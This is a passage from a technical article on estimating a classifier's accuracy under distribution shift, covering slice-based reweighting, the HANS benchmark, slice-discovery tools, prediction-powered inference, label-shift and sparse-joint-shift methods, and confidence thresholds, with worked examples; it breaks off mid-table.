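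Memoli Buffa and Del Corro then tested open-ended conversations, where another language model graded the answers. They divided the conversations into 11 categories, such as creative writing, and predicted the average grade in each category from the other ten. For four of the nine models, predicted and actual grades correlated strongly, at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Slices chosen on the science questions would also have been the wrong ones for the conversations. The total entropy of an answer was among the best signals for the science questions but nearly useless for the conversations, where the mean worked better.

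Earlier work on language models found the same problem. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) trained a model on confidence scores to predict how accurate a language model would be on a new task. The predictions were about as good as estimates from 40 labelled examples per task, but no method in the comparison was reliable in every setting. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, improved calibration on new types of questions, but noticeable errors remained.

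Agreement may be a more stable signal than a single model's probabilities. For the shift from MNLI to SNLI, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) estimated the accuracy of fine-tuned language models from their average confidence and from how often different models agree. The confidence estimate missed the true accuracy by 3.8% of its value, and the agreement estimate by 2.1%. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method based on agreement between a model's own answers had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the mathematics problems changed, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

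Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that different prompts, answer formats or sampling settings can also shift a language model's entropy without changing its abilities. For example, if an operator raises the sampling temperature between the source and the target data, more answers may fall into the high-entropy slices, which would lower the estimated accuracy whether or not the model makes more mistakes. The researchers recommend retraining the estimator whenever such settings change, which requires new labelled answers.

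## The HANS test: how much the estimate depends on the groups chosen

With nine general slices, Mandoline's estimates for the MNLI pairs were off by 3.6 points on average. In another language inference experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the slices, and the error ranged from 0.6 to 16.9 points.

The source data was mostly SNLI. The target was HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a dataset that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to detect models that rely on shortcuts.

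### Sentence pairs that share all their words

In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, which is called lexical overlap. A model that treats lexical overlap as a sign of entailment correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

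HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a premise implies any unbroken sequence of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other is to assume that a premise implies any complete clause or phrase within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for which it works and five for which it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, so half of the pairs are entailments.

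Models learn these shortcuts because the training data rarely contradicts them. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. All four did well on the MNLI test set, but on HANS they answered "entailment" almost every time. They were nearly always right when that was the correct answer, but when it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases.

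This problem is hard to detect using SNLI because only 1.7% of its pairs with lexical overlap are non-entailments, compared with half of those in HANS.

### What a slice for overlap misses

Suppose a model answers "entailment" for every pair with lexical overlap. It is right on 98.3% of such pairs in SNLI and 50% of those in HANS. If overlap is the only slice, every HANS pair falls into one cell, and the estimate is the model's source accuracy in that cell. With SNLI alone as the source, the estimate would be 98.3%, which is 48.3 points too high. By the formula for the error that remains after reweighting, this entire error comes from the drop in accuracy within the cell from SNLI to HANS.

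A careful reader would label a given pair the same way in either dataset, so the labels mean the same thing in both. The user has missed a property that shifts between the datasets, which is whether the hypothesis preserves who did what to whom. A simple rule that detects passive sentences would not capture this property, because HANS contains passives in both kinds of pair. Slices based on the model's confidence would help only if the model were less confident on the pairs it gets wrong.

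Chen and colleagues made the task easier by moving 300 random labeled HANS pairs into the source. In an example where SNLI contributes 10,000 pairs, 200 of them with overlap, the overlap cell contains 500 source pairs. The model is right on about 197 of the 200 from SNLI and 150 of the 300 from HANS. The estimate is about 69%, still 19 points too high, because the SNLI pairs in the cell share the overlap feature with the HANS pairs but are far easier for this model.

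For the eight models in the actual experiment, the error fell from 16.9 to 11.8, 6.9 and 5.9 points as Chen and colleagues added slices. They reduced it to 0.6 points by adding a slice from a classifier fine-tuned to distinguish source from target examples. Weighting by this classifier alone gave an error of 1.2 points.

### Would the 300 labels have been enough?

The fine-tuned classifier separated the HANS pairs perfectly from the SNLI pairs. In the example above, HANS pairs make up 2.9% of the source and 100% of the target, so each gets a weight of about 34, while every SNLI pair gets a weight of 0. The estimate is then the model's accuracy on the 300 HANS pairs, perhaps with small adjustments for the other slices, so a user could get almost the same number from those pairs alone, without SNLI or any weights.

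When a model's accuracy is 50%, estimating it by counting correct answers on 300 random pairs gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an average absolute error of about 2.3 points. The first four sets of slices gave much larger errors. Combining the 300 pairs with SNLI made the estimates worse when the slices did not separate the two datasets.

The errors of 0.6 and 1.2 points are smaller than one would expect from a plain count, but this could be luck. All eight models shared the same 300 pairs, and models that always answer "entailment" make the same mistakes. If all eight always gave that answer, a plain count would be off by no more than 0.6 points about one time in six, and by no more than 1.2 points about one time in three. The other slices may also have helped, for instance by correcting for too many passives among the 300 pairs.

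Counting works here because the 300 pairs are a random sample of the target. In practice, the labelled examples that resemble the target may be left over from an earlier project and contain the wrong mix of sentences. A plain count would then be biased, and reweighting by suitable slices could correct the bias. However, the experiment does not show that SNLI labels alone are enough to estimate accuracy on HANS. Without the 300 pairs, the source would have no examples in the classifier's slice to reweight.

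### Five estimates and no way to choose

Suppose the true accuracy is 50% and every estimate is too high. The five sets of slices would then give estimates of 66.9%, 61.8%, 56.9%, 55.9% and 50.6%. A user without target labels couldn't tell which is closest. The third and fourth differ by only one point, so the user might conclude that the estimate has stopped changing, but the next slice lowers it by 5.3 points.

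Cross-validation can't show which slices to use because, as Chen and colleagues note, it would require target labels. The effective sample size doesn't show this either. In the example with 10,000 SNLI pairs, it is higher with the overlap slice (500), which gives a very wrong estimate, than with the slice that separates HANS from SNLI (300). A user who tries many sets of slices may also stop at the one that gives the estimate they like best. Writing down the list of slices before computing any estimate at least prevents this.

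### Slices need both an accuracy gap and a shift

If accuracy within the cells stays the same, the earlier formula for the effect of a changed mix has a simple form for a single slice:

target accuracy − source accuracy = (t − s) · (a₁ − a₀).

Here s and t are the slice's shares of the source and the target, and a₁ and a₀ are the model's accuracies inside and outside the slice. Reweighting by a slice therefore changes the estimate only if s differs from t and a₁ differs from a₀.

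An analyst can estimate both factors from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and use their product to rank a long list of candidate slices. Overlapping slices complicate the ranking because a slice with no effect by itself may matter in combination with another. The ranking also covers only slices that a person or program has identified.

Many candidate slices come from metadata, such as the date, the hospital or the type of camera. Others come from handwritten rules, like the keyword searches for identity groups, or from the model's own outputs. Software can also search for slices automatically, but most such tools look for only one of the two factors.

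### Tools that search for errors

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches labelled validation data for groups such as "education = doctorate" on which a model does badly. It compares the model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) inside and outside each slice. A slice qualifies if the difference is statistically significant and its effect size,

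φ = √2 · (loss inside − loss outside) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²),

is large enough, where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the loss inside and outside. For a model that predicts income from census data, the average loss was 0.35 overall and 0.56 for people with doctorates, an effect size of 0.33.

A search through many slices turns up some that look bad only by chance. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, so Slice Finder limits the rate of false discoveries as it searches. The same problem can distort an accuracy estimate. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 100 separate slices with 50 examples each. On the worst-looking slice, its measured accuracy would typically be about 78%. If that slice were 20 percentage points more common in the target data than in the source data, reweighting would lower the estimate by more than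 2 points, even though the model's true accuracy would still be 90%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which examines reports of language models' failures, requires the search for slices to be separate from their validation. For reweighting, this means finding the slices on one part of the source data and measuring accuracy on another.

Slice Finder uses heuristics to limit its search. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give an exact method that finds the slices with the highest

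score = α · (slice error / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / slice size − 1),

where n is the number of examples and α sets the importance of error relative to size. SliceLine returns only slices with a positive score, and by default α is 0.5. The bank's online payments have an error rate of 30%, compared with 10% overall, and make up 200 of the 1,000 source examples. Their score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so SliceLine would leave them out, although they account for the whole drop in accuracy on the target. The penalty for small slices makes sense for improving a model on data like the source. For reweighting, a slice that is rare in the source may be the most important one, and a user would have to raise α.

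Photographs and sound recordings have no table of features to search. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents inputs and text as points in the same space. It groups inputs that lie close together and on which the model makes similar mistakes, then picks the phrase that best describes each group. It found 36% of the known slices in 1,235 test cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security when a model also fails on slices the tools missed.

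More recent tools use language models to propose slices. One approach in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) asks a language model to describe the kinds of questions that cause another model's errors, given a list of its mistakes. The instructions forbid vague words like "complex", which would also make poor slicing functions. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a vision-language model locate the proposed properties in images and tests them statistically. *HiBug2* (2025) also uses GPT to suggest slices that may cause errors but are missing from the validation data. A user could check whether these slices occur in the target data, but could not measure accuracy on them from the source data.

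People still have to make some of the decisions. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) select mistakes that probably belong together and ask an annotator to confirm that they do. In toxicity classification, 2 to 10% of the available membership labels were enough for competitive accuracy on several slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that the number of slices strongly affects their quality, though users often choose that number by rule of thumb.

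Some discovered slices can't be used for reweighting because assigning examples to them requires labels. Domino and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) define slicing functions that take both the input and its correct label. On HANS, the ideal error slice would be "pairs with overlap that are not entailments", which can't be applied to unlabelled pairs. The user has to replace such a slice with a rule that needs only the input, perhaps starting from Domino's description.

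Searching SNLI for errors would probably not reveal the problem with HANS. SliceLine by default requires at least 32 examples per slice, and if SNLI contains 200 pairs with overlap, only three or four of them are non-entailments.

### Tools that search for differences

Other methods compare the source and target inputs, so they need no labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a baseline in which a language model lists the differences between pairs of documents from two datasets and then summarises or clusters them into a few hypotheses. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) pairs prompts from the most typical tenth of the source with prompts from the tenth of the target that least resembles the source, and a person notes the differences.

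These methods find properties that shift, whether or not they affect accuracy. A comparison of SNLI and HANS would show that HANS often mentions judges, actors and lawyers, because its templates draw on a small vocabulary. Weighting by these words could make the estimate depend mostly on a few irrelevant SNLI pairs. To find out whether a property affects accuracy, the user needs source examples with and without it, or some knowledge of how the model works.

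### Checking the slices on the source data

A user can test a set of slices on the labelled source data. If that data comes from several years, genres or hospitals, one of them can serve as a mock target. The user hides its labels, estimates the model's accuracy on it using the labels from the rest, and compares the estimate with the true accuracy. Large errors show that the slices miss some difference between the mock target and the rest that affects accuracy.

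The mock target should differ from the source in a property that is not on the list of slices. Changing only how common the slices are would make the test too easy, as it was for the blurry photographs. The test also covers only the kinds of change found in the source. SNLI's three or four pairs that break the overlap shortcut are too few to build a mock target like HANS.

Another easy check is to compare the estimates from several reasonable sets of slices. In the HANS example, estimates from 51% to 67% would show that the choice of slices matters a lot. But close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the sets may omit the same property.

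### Labelling a few target examples

Labelling a few target examples can reveal a large error in the estimate. If the slice-based estimate is 98.3% but the true accuracy is 50%, the model will make at least two mistakes on ten random HANS pairs 99% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time if its accuracy really were 98.3%. Labelling a few examples from each large cell also directly tests whether accuracy within the cells has stayed the same.

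Detecting smaller errors requires many more labels. With 100 labels and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 10 points. This would typically be enough to reject the estimates that were off by 16.9 and 11.8 points, but not those off by 6.9 and 5.9 points. Even with 300 labels, the margin is 5.7 points. Chen and colleagues also mention active evaluation, in which the analyst chooses which target examples to label.

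The labels can also correct an estimate instead of only testing it. Prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies to the evaluation of language models, combines a few labelled examples with predictions for many unlabelled ones. Let g(x) be a prediction of whether the model is right on x. With L labelled and U unlabelled target examples, the estimate is

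(λ / U) Σ g(xⱼ) + (1 / L) Σ (cᵢ − λ · g(xᵢ)),

where j runs over the unlabelled examples, i over the labelled ones, and λ sets how much the predictions count.

We can use the source accuracy of each example's cell as g(x). With λ = 1, the first term is then the slice-weighted estimate, and the second is its average error on the labelled target examples. For any fixed λ, the result is right on average even if the slices are badly chosen, as long as the labelled examples are a random sample of the target.

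If overlap is the only slice and SNLI the only source, g(x) is 98.3% for every HANS pair. With 150 correct answers among 300 labelled pairs, the estimate is 98.3% + (50% − 98.3%) = 50%. The correction removes the bias, but the standard error is still 2.9 points, because a prediction that is the same for every pair adds no information. If better slices correctly predicted 90% accuracy on half the pairs and 10% on the other half, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points, the same as from counting correct answers on roughly 800 labelled pairs.

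In practice, the analyst usually chooses λ from the same labels, and with few labels this can make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data the predictions help only if their correlation with the true values is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The minimum correlation is 0.06 for 300 labels and 0.33 for 11. These figures are a rough guide here, because correctness is either 0 or 1 and so is not normally distributed.

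*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels needed, which match the classical formulas when the predictions are useless. An analyst who wants the accuracy in every cell may have only a few labels for each. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use labels from related groups to improve the predictions for each group. This substantially narrowed the confidence intervals on a large set of human annotations when labels were scarce.

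## Two readings of the same data: do the inputs shift or the labels?

The estimates so far rely mostly on the assumption of covariate shift, at least within the chosen slices. If the labels have shifted instead, the right estimate may be quite different, even though the unlabelled data can be the same in both cases.

Suppose a model predicts an infection whenever a patient has a cough. In the source data, half the patients are infected, and 90% of the infected patients cough, compared with 30% of the others. The model is right about 90% of the infected patients and 70% of the others, so its accuracy is 80%. In the target data, nobody knows who is infected, but 78% of the patients cough, compared with 60% in the source data.

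A rise in the share of a clinic's patients who have a cough has at least two possible explanations. A new referral rule may be sending more coughing patients to the clinic. A patient with a cough is then as likely to have the infection as before, which makes this a covariate shift. Or an epidemic may have given more patients the infection. The infection still causes a cough as often as before, which makes this a label shift.

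| | Source | Target after the new referral rule | Target during an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, infected | 45% | 58.5% | 72% |
| Cough, not infected | 15% | 19.5% | 6% |
| No cough, infected | 5% | 2.75% | 8% |
| No cough, not infected | 35% | 19.25% | 14% |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 77.75% | 86% |

In the source data, the model is right about 75% of coughing patients and 87.5% of the others. In the target data, 78% of patients cough. If the referral rule changed, the target accuracy is 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5% = 77.75%. If there is an epidemic, the share q of infected patients must satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, so q is 80%. The model is right about 90% of infected patients and 70% of uninfected ones, so the target accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

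So the accuracy falls in one case and rises in the other. But 78% of patients cough in both, and more unlabelled patients would not help the analyst tell the two apart.

Knowing whether the label causes the inputs can help the analyst choose between the two readings. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) describes label shift as reasonable when it does, as when a disease causes symptoms. However, the referral rule produces a covariate shift even though the disease causes the cough, because the rule selects patients by their symptoms. The analyst therefore also needs to know how the patients were selected.

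### When target accuracy is identifiable

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Proposition 1) that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the probability of each label given the input is identifiable in the target. A quantity is identifiable if the labelled source distribution, the unlabelled target distribution and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it.

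Anyone who knows these probabilities can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. To show the converse, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities fit the same data. We can then construct a classifier that, wherever the two sets differ, predicts a label that is more likely under the first set than under the second. Its accuracy is higher under the first set, so the data alone do not determine its accuracy.

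At the clinic, a coughing patient has a 92% chance of being infected in the epidemic and a 75% chance after the new referral rule. For a patient without a cough, the chances are 36% and 12.5%. The construction therefore gives a model that always predicts infection. This model is right 80% of the time in the epidemic and 61.25% after the new rule. The gap is 18.75 points, compared with 8.25 points for the original model.

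It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a continuous input that has a different normal distribution for each of two labels. If the proportions of the two distributions change, the target inputs fit both label shift and covariate shift exactly. More detailed inputs are therefore not enough to determine which shift occurred.

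In this example, the two explanations give the same error rate for some classifiers. Garg and colleagues say the rates differ for every classifier, but their final formula has the wrong sign on one term. Suppose that 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others cough, and that half the source patients are infected. The model's accuracy is then 80% under both explanations, whatever the new share of coughing patients. Proposition 1 still holds, because it concerns what an analyst can guarantee for all classifiers.

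The result means that no method can give the right accuracy for every model and every shift, even with unlimited data. A method may still work if it makes an assumption about the shift, or may usually be accurate on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose a method based on a confidence threshold and acknowledge that it must also fail on some shifts.

The result also doesn't apply once the analyst has some target labels. The infection rate among target patients is 61% under one explanation and 80% under the other. If one of them is right, the clinic can test 60 random target patients and use the share infected to choose correctly about 95% of the time. Using only the model's accuracy on the tested patients, it would need about 230 tests to be as reliable.

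### Reweighting by label

If only the label frequencies have changed, each source example needs the weight pₜ(y) / pₛ(y), which depends on its label alone. The target has no labels to count, but Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, infer the weights from the model's predictions. Under label shift, the model makes each prediction equally often for examples with a given label in the source and the target. The share of target examples for which it predicts class i is therefore

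pₜ(ŷ = i) = Σ pₛ(ŷ = i, y = j) · wⱼ,

where ŷ is the prediction and the sum runs over the labels j. The analyst gets the left side by counting predictions on the target data. The probabilities on the right come from the confusion matrix, which records how often each prediction occurs together with each label in the source. There is one equation for each class, and so as many equations as unknown weights. At the clinic, with w₁ for infected patients and w₀ for the others, they are

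0.45w₁ + 0.15w₀ = 0.78 and 0.05w₁ + 0.35w₀ = 0.22.

The solution is w₁ = 1.6 and w₀ = 0.4, so the estimated accuracy is 1.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 35% = 86%, as before. We used the same algebra earlier to find the true share of comments with a given property from a keyword rule's detection and false-alarm rates.

Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation (BBSE), because it uses only the model's outputs. It works for photographs as well as for a single symptom, since the model reduces any input to a prediction. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible, which means the equations have exactly one solution. With two classes, this requires the model to predict an infection at different rates for patients with and without one.

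The estimated label frequencies get noisier as these two rates get closer. The estimated share of infected patients is the share of positive predictions minus 0.3, divided by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so an error of 1 point in the share of positive predictions becomes an error of 1.7 points. If the rates were 55% and 45%, the same error would become 10 points. The accuracy estimate is less sensitive, changing by only 0.2 points for each 1-point change in the estimated share of infected patients, because the model's accuracies on the two groups are 20 points apart.

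*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes several variants. One builds the confusion matrix from the model's probabilities instead of its final predictions, and another penalises weights that are far from 1. The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights to

maximise Eₜ( log Σ pₛ(y | x) · w_y ), subject to Σ pₛ(y) · w_y = 1 and w_y ≥ 0,

with the model's stated probabilities in place of pₛ(y | x). *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts the confusion-matrix and maximum-likelihood approaches as the state of the art for correcting a finished model. It points out that the original maximum-likelihood paper assumed reasonably accurate probabilities, which later work rarely mentions.

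The equations sometimes show that label shift can't be the whole explanation. If 95% of the target patients coughed, the solution for w₀ would be −0.17, and a negative weight is impossible except through sampling error. But any share between 30% and 90% gives valid weights, even if the label-shift assumption is wrong. At 78%, an analyst who assumed label shift after a change in the referral rule would get an estimate 8.25 points too high.

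### Narrower intervals under label shift

Lee, Ma and Zhao show how to estimate averages in the target as precisely as possible under label shift. Their method covers any average of a known function of inputs and labels, and accuracy is one such average. Written for accuracy, the estimate is

(1/U) Σ b(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) · (cᵢ − b(xᵢ)),

where j runs over the U unlabelled target examples, i runs over the n labelled source examples, and c again marks a correct answer. The formula resembles prediction-powered inference, but the correction comes from the source labels, so the method needs no target labels.

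For each label, the function b must average to the model's accuracy on that group. At the clinic, this means 90% over infected patients and 70% over the others. The only solution is 93.3% for a patient with a cough and 60% for one without. Averaging these values over the target gives 0.78 × 93.3% + 0.22 × 60% = 86%, and the correction is zero apart from sampling error.

With more detailed inputs, many functions meet this requirement. Lee and colleagues derive the one that gives the smallest variance in large samples. This function depends on the unknown label weights, so they start from a guess, use it to get a consistent estimate of the weights, and calculate b from that estimate.

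They tested the method in a simulation with 500 observations and a deliberately wrong initial guess, estimating the average of a numerical outcome. Compared with using the exact weights, the mean squared error was about 7% higher for the new method, 37% higher for one of their earlier estimators, and almost 20 times as high for plain reweighting with the wrong guess. The new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 96 to 97% of the time, compared with only 22% for plain reweighting.

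Lee and colleagues also estimated how many of 329,832 underwater images from 2014 showed plankton, using 421,238 labelled images from 2013. All the methods gave estimates between 39,152 and 39,176. The 95% interval was 8,466 images wide with prediction-powered inference, 578 with simple reweighting by label and 433 with the new method.

None of these intervals accounts for changes in anything other than the label frequencies. At the clinic, a more efficient method would give a narrower interval around 86%, even if the true accuracy were 77.75%.

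### When labels and a few features shift together

In practice, labels and inputs often shift together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a cancer model developed in rich countries and then used in a poorer one. Hospitals there may have many more young patients, and cancer may also be more common among the elderly than it was in the rich countries. Neither label shift nor covariate shift describes this change.

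Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose an intermediate assumption, sparse joint shift. The labels and at most m of the d features may shift in any way, but the other features must keep the same distribution given the label and the shifted features. With I for the shifted features and R for the rest, this means

pₛ(x_R | x_I, y) = pₜ(x_R | x_I, y).

The weight of an example is then pₜ(x_I, y) / pₛ(x_I, y). This is like weighting by cells in Mandoline, except that the label also helps define each cell. Label shift is the special case in which no features shift. The definition also includes covariate shifts caused by changes in only a few features.

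If the analyst knows that age is the only shifted feature, the problem reduces to label shift within each age group, and the analyst can find the weights by solving the BBSE equations separately for young and old patients. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, similarly interprets an identifiability result for sparse joint shift as a generalisation of the confusion-matrix method.

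An analyst who doesn't know which features have shifted needs a stronger condition, which must hold for every other set of up to m features that might have shifted instead of the true set. When the values of the features in both sets are held fixed, the source densities for the different labels must be linearly independent as functions of the remaining features, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With two labels, the remaining features must still have different distributions for positive and negative examples.

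The clinic fails this condition if it records only cough, because no other feature remains. Suppose it also records fever, which occurs in 80% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected patients, whether or not they cough. If these rates have stayed the same, 68% of target patients will have a fever if there is an epidemic, but only 57% if the referral rule has changed, so the analyst can tell the two explanations apart.

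However, this works only if the analyst knows that fever has not shifted. An epidemic in which 70% of infected patients and 3% of the others had a fever would produce the same combinations of cough and fever as the referral rule, but the model's accuracy would be 86% instead of 77.75%. If only one feature can have shifted together with the labels, a third symptom that depends on the infection would let the analyst tell the two explanations apart, because it would have to be stable under both.

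Chen, Zaharia and Zou note that the condition can fail when m is more than half of d, because two candidate sets may then together include every feature. It can also fail when m is exactly half of d, as with cough and fever. Whenever the condition fails, some pair of source and target distributions is not identifiable.

Tasche shows that if sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set. An analyst who allows for too many shifted features therefore doesn't violate the assumption, but has fewer stable features from which to infer the labels.

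*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that sparse joint shift should be identifiable most of the time. Factorizable joint shift, however, is never identifiable with two labels. It allows the weight to be any function of the input times any function of the label, so it includes the referral rule, the epidemic and many cases in between. In one such case, 70% of the target patients have the infection and the accuracy is about 83%.

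### How SEES fits the weights

Chen, Zaharia and Zou estimate the weights with a procedure they call SEES. It looks for a weight function that makes the source inputs match the target inputs:

minimise D( pₜ(x), Σ w(x, y) · pₛ(x, y) ),

where D measures the difference between two distributions, the sum runs over the labels, and w may depend on the label and at most m features. The estimate is again the weighted source accuracy.

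The version for continuous features, SEES-c, uses the KL divergence, which leads to

maximise Eₜ( log Σ pₛ(y | x) · w(x, y) ) − η · penalty, subject to Eₛ(w) = 1 and w ≥ 0.

The model's own probabilities replace pₛ(y | x). The penalty grows with each feature's influence on the weights, which encourages using few features, and η sets the penalty's strength. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward using more features. Tasche also reports inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could make the best solution harder to find.

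Without the penalty, two methods described earlier are special cases of this objective. If the weights depend only on the input, the sum reduces to w(x), and we get KLIEP. If they depend only on the label, we get the maximum-likelihood method for label shift.

SEES-d, the version for discrete features, tries every set of m shifted features. For each set, it uses least squares to find the weights that best reproduce the target's joint frequencies of the model's predictions and groups of 2m features. Groups of this size are large enough to contain both the candidate set and the true one. SEES-d keeps the set with the best match and reports those features as the explanation for the shift. With enough data, and if the model's predictions satisfy a similar independence condition, it finds the right features and its weights approach the exact ones.

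### A simulated change in COVID-19 tests

Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested SEES on Israeli records from January 2022, where the task was to predict whether a person would test positive for COVID-19. In the source data, 40% of both young and old people tested positive. In the target data, the researchers raised this to 50% of the young and 80% of the old, to imitate a variant that affects older people more. The exact weights are 2 for old people who test positive and 1/3 for old people who test negative. For young people, they are 1.25 for those who test positive and 0.83 for those who test negative.

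The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 percentage points between source and target. SEES-d estimated a difference of 16.7 points, SEES-c 18.4, BBSE 26.3 and KLIEP 1.6. Using weights from a classifier that separates source and target inputs gave an estimate of 0.4 points.

SEES-d probably came so close by chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment 200 times, its estimates had a variance of 0.0033, or a standard deviation of 5.7 points. They call this small, but it is more than a third of the change the method had to estimate. The standard deviation of SEES-c was only 0.4 points, so its error of 2.9 points was mostly bias.

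The researchers also compared the methods on three kinds of shift in the same records. The errors given here are in percentage points and are the square roots of the published squared errors.

| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift in age | Joint shift of labels and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| BBSE | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
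| Classifier weights | 5.4 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

BBSE did well under label shift but was off by almost 18 points under covariate shift, while KLIEP and the classifier weights did better under covariate shift. Both versions of SEES had errors below 5 points in every column, but under covariate shift they did worse than KLIEP and the classifier weights, which assume that kind of shift.

More data does not correct a wrong assumption about what shifted. In simulations using data on bank customers, COVID-19 tests and credit defaults, the labels shifted together with one feature. As the samples grew, the errors of SEES fell, while those of BBSE and KLIEP hardly changed. With the sample size fixed at 10,000, the errors of SEES usually rose as more features shifted.

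SEES-d also needs a value for m. When three features in the COVID-19 data had shifted, values from 2 to 5 gave similar errors, and values further from three gave larger ones. The method worked with m at 5 even though the identifiability condition can't hold there, because a candidate set and the three shifted features can together include every feature in the data. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset.

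### Differences between states and years

In these simulations, the researchers chose which features shifted, which favours a method that looks for a few shifted features. They also tested real shifts in American census data, using models that predicted whether a person had a job, earned more than $50,000 or had health insurance. For employment and income, they trained a model on data from one state and estimated its accuracy in another, with four states for each task. For insurance, they trained on one year of Iowa data and estimated accuracy in another, with three years in all. The table gives the root mean square errors in percentage points for a neural network and for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees.

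| Task | Model | BBSE | KLIEP | SEES-c | SEES-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Gradient boosting | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Employment | Neural network | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Income | Gradient boosting | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Income | Neural network | 9.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Insurance | Gradient boosting | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Insurance | Neural network | 10.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

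SEES-c had the lowest error in every row. When the researchers also tested single decision trees, SEES-c was the most accurate on two of the three tasks and SEES-d on the other. The paper's headline figure, a 66% reduction in error, compares SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance data. BBSE did much better than KLIEP there, and SEES-c's error was only 19% lower than BBSE's, while SEES-d's was slightly higher. The results don't include the unadjusted source accuracy, so we can't tell how much any of the methods improved on it.

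Such comparisons are an unreliable way to tell whether the labels or the inputs have shifted, as the insurance results show. With gradient boosting, BBSE had less than half the error of KLIEP, which seems to point to label shift, but with the neural network BBSE was less accurate than KLIEP, although the people and the years were the same.

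## Image and text benchmarks: thresholded confidence against reweighting

An analyst who can't tell whether the inputs or the labels have shifted might skip reweighting and use only the model's confidence on the target data. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no estimate works for every shift, also proposed a practical method of this kind, average thresholded confidence (ATC). In their tests on images and text, ATC usually estimated accuracy much better than reweighting did, but the reweighting didn't use slices chosen by someone who knew what had changed.

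### Ten scores and a threshold

ATC gives each prediction a score, which is either the probability of the predicted class or the negative of the entropy, so that a higher score means more confidence. On the labelled source data, the analyst looks for the threshold τ at which

share of source examples with a score below τ = source error rate.

The estimated error rate on the target is then the share of target examples with a score below the same τ. Here are ten invented source examples and ten invented target examples, with the predicted class's probability as the score:

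| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source score (%) | 99 | 97 | 95 | 92 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Target score (%) | 98 | 94 | 91 | 86 | 78 | 72 | 68 | 63 | 58 | 52 |

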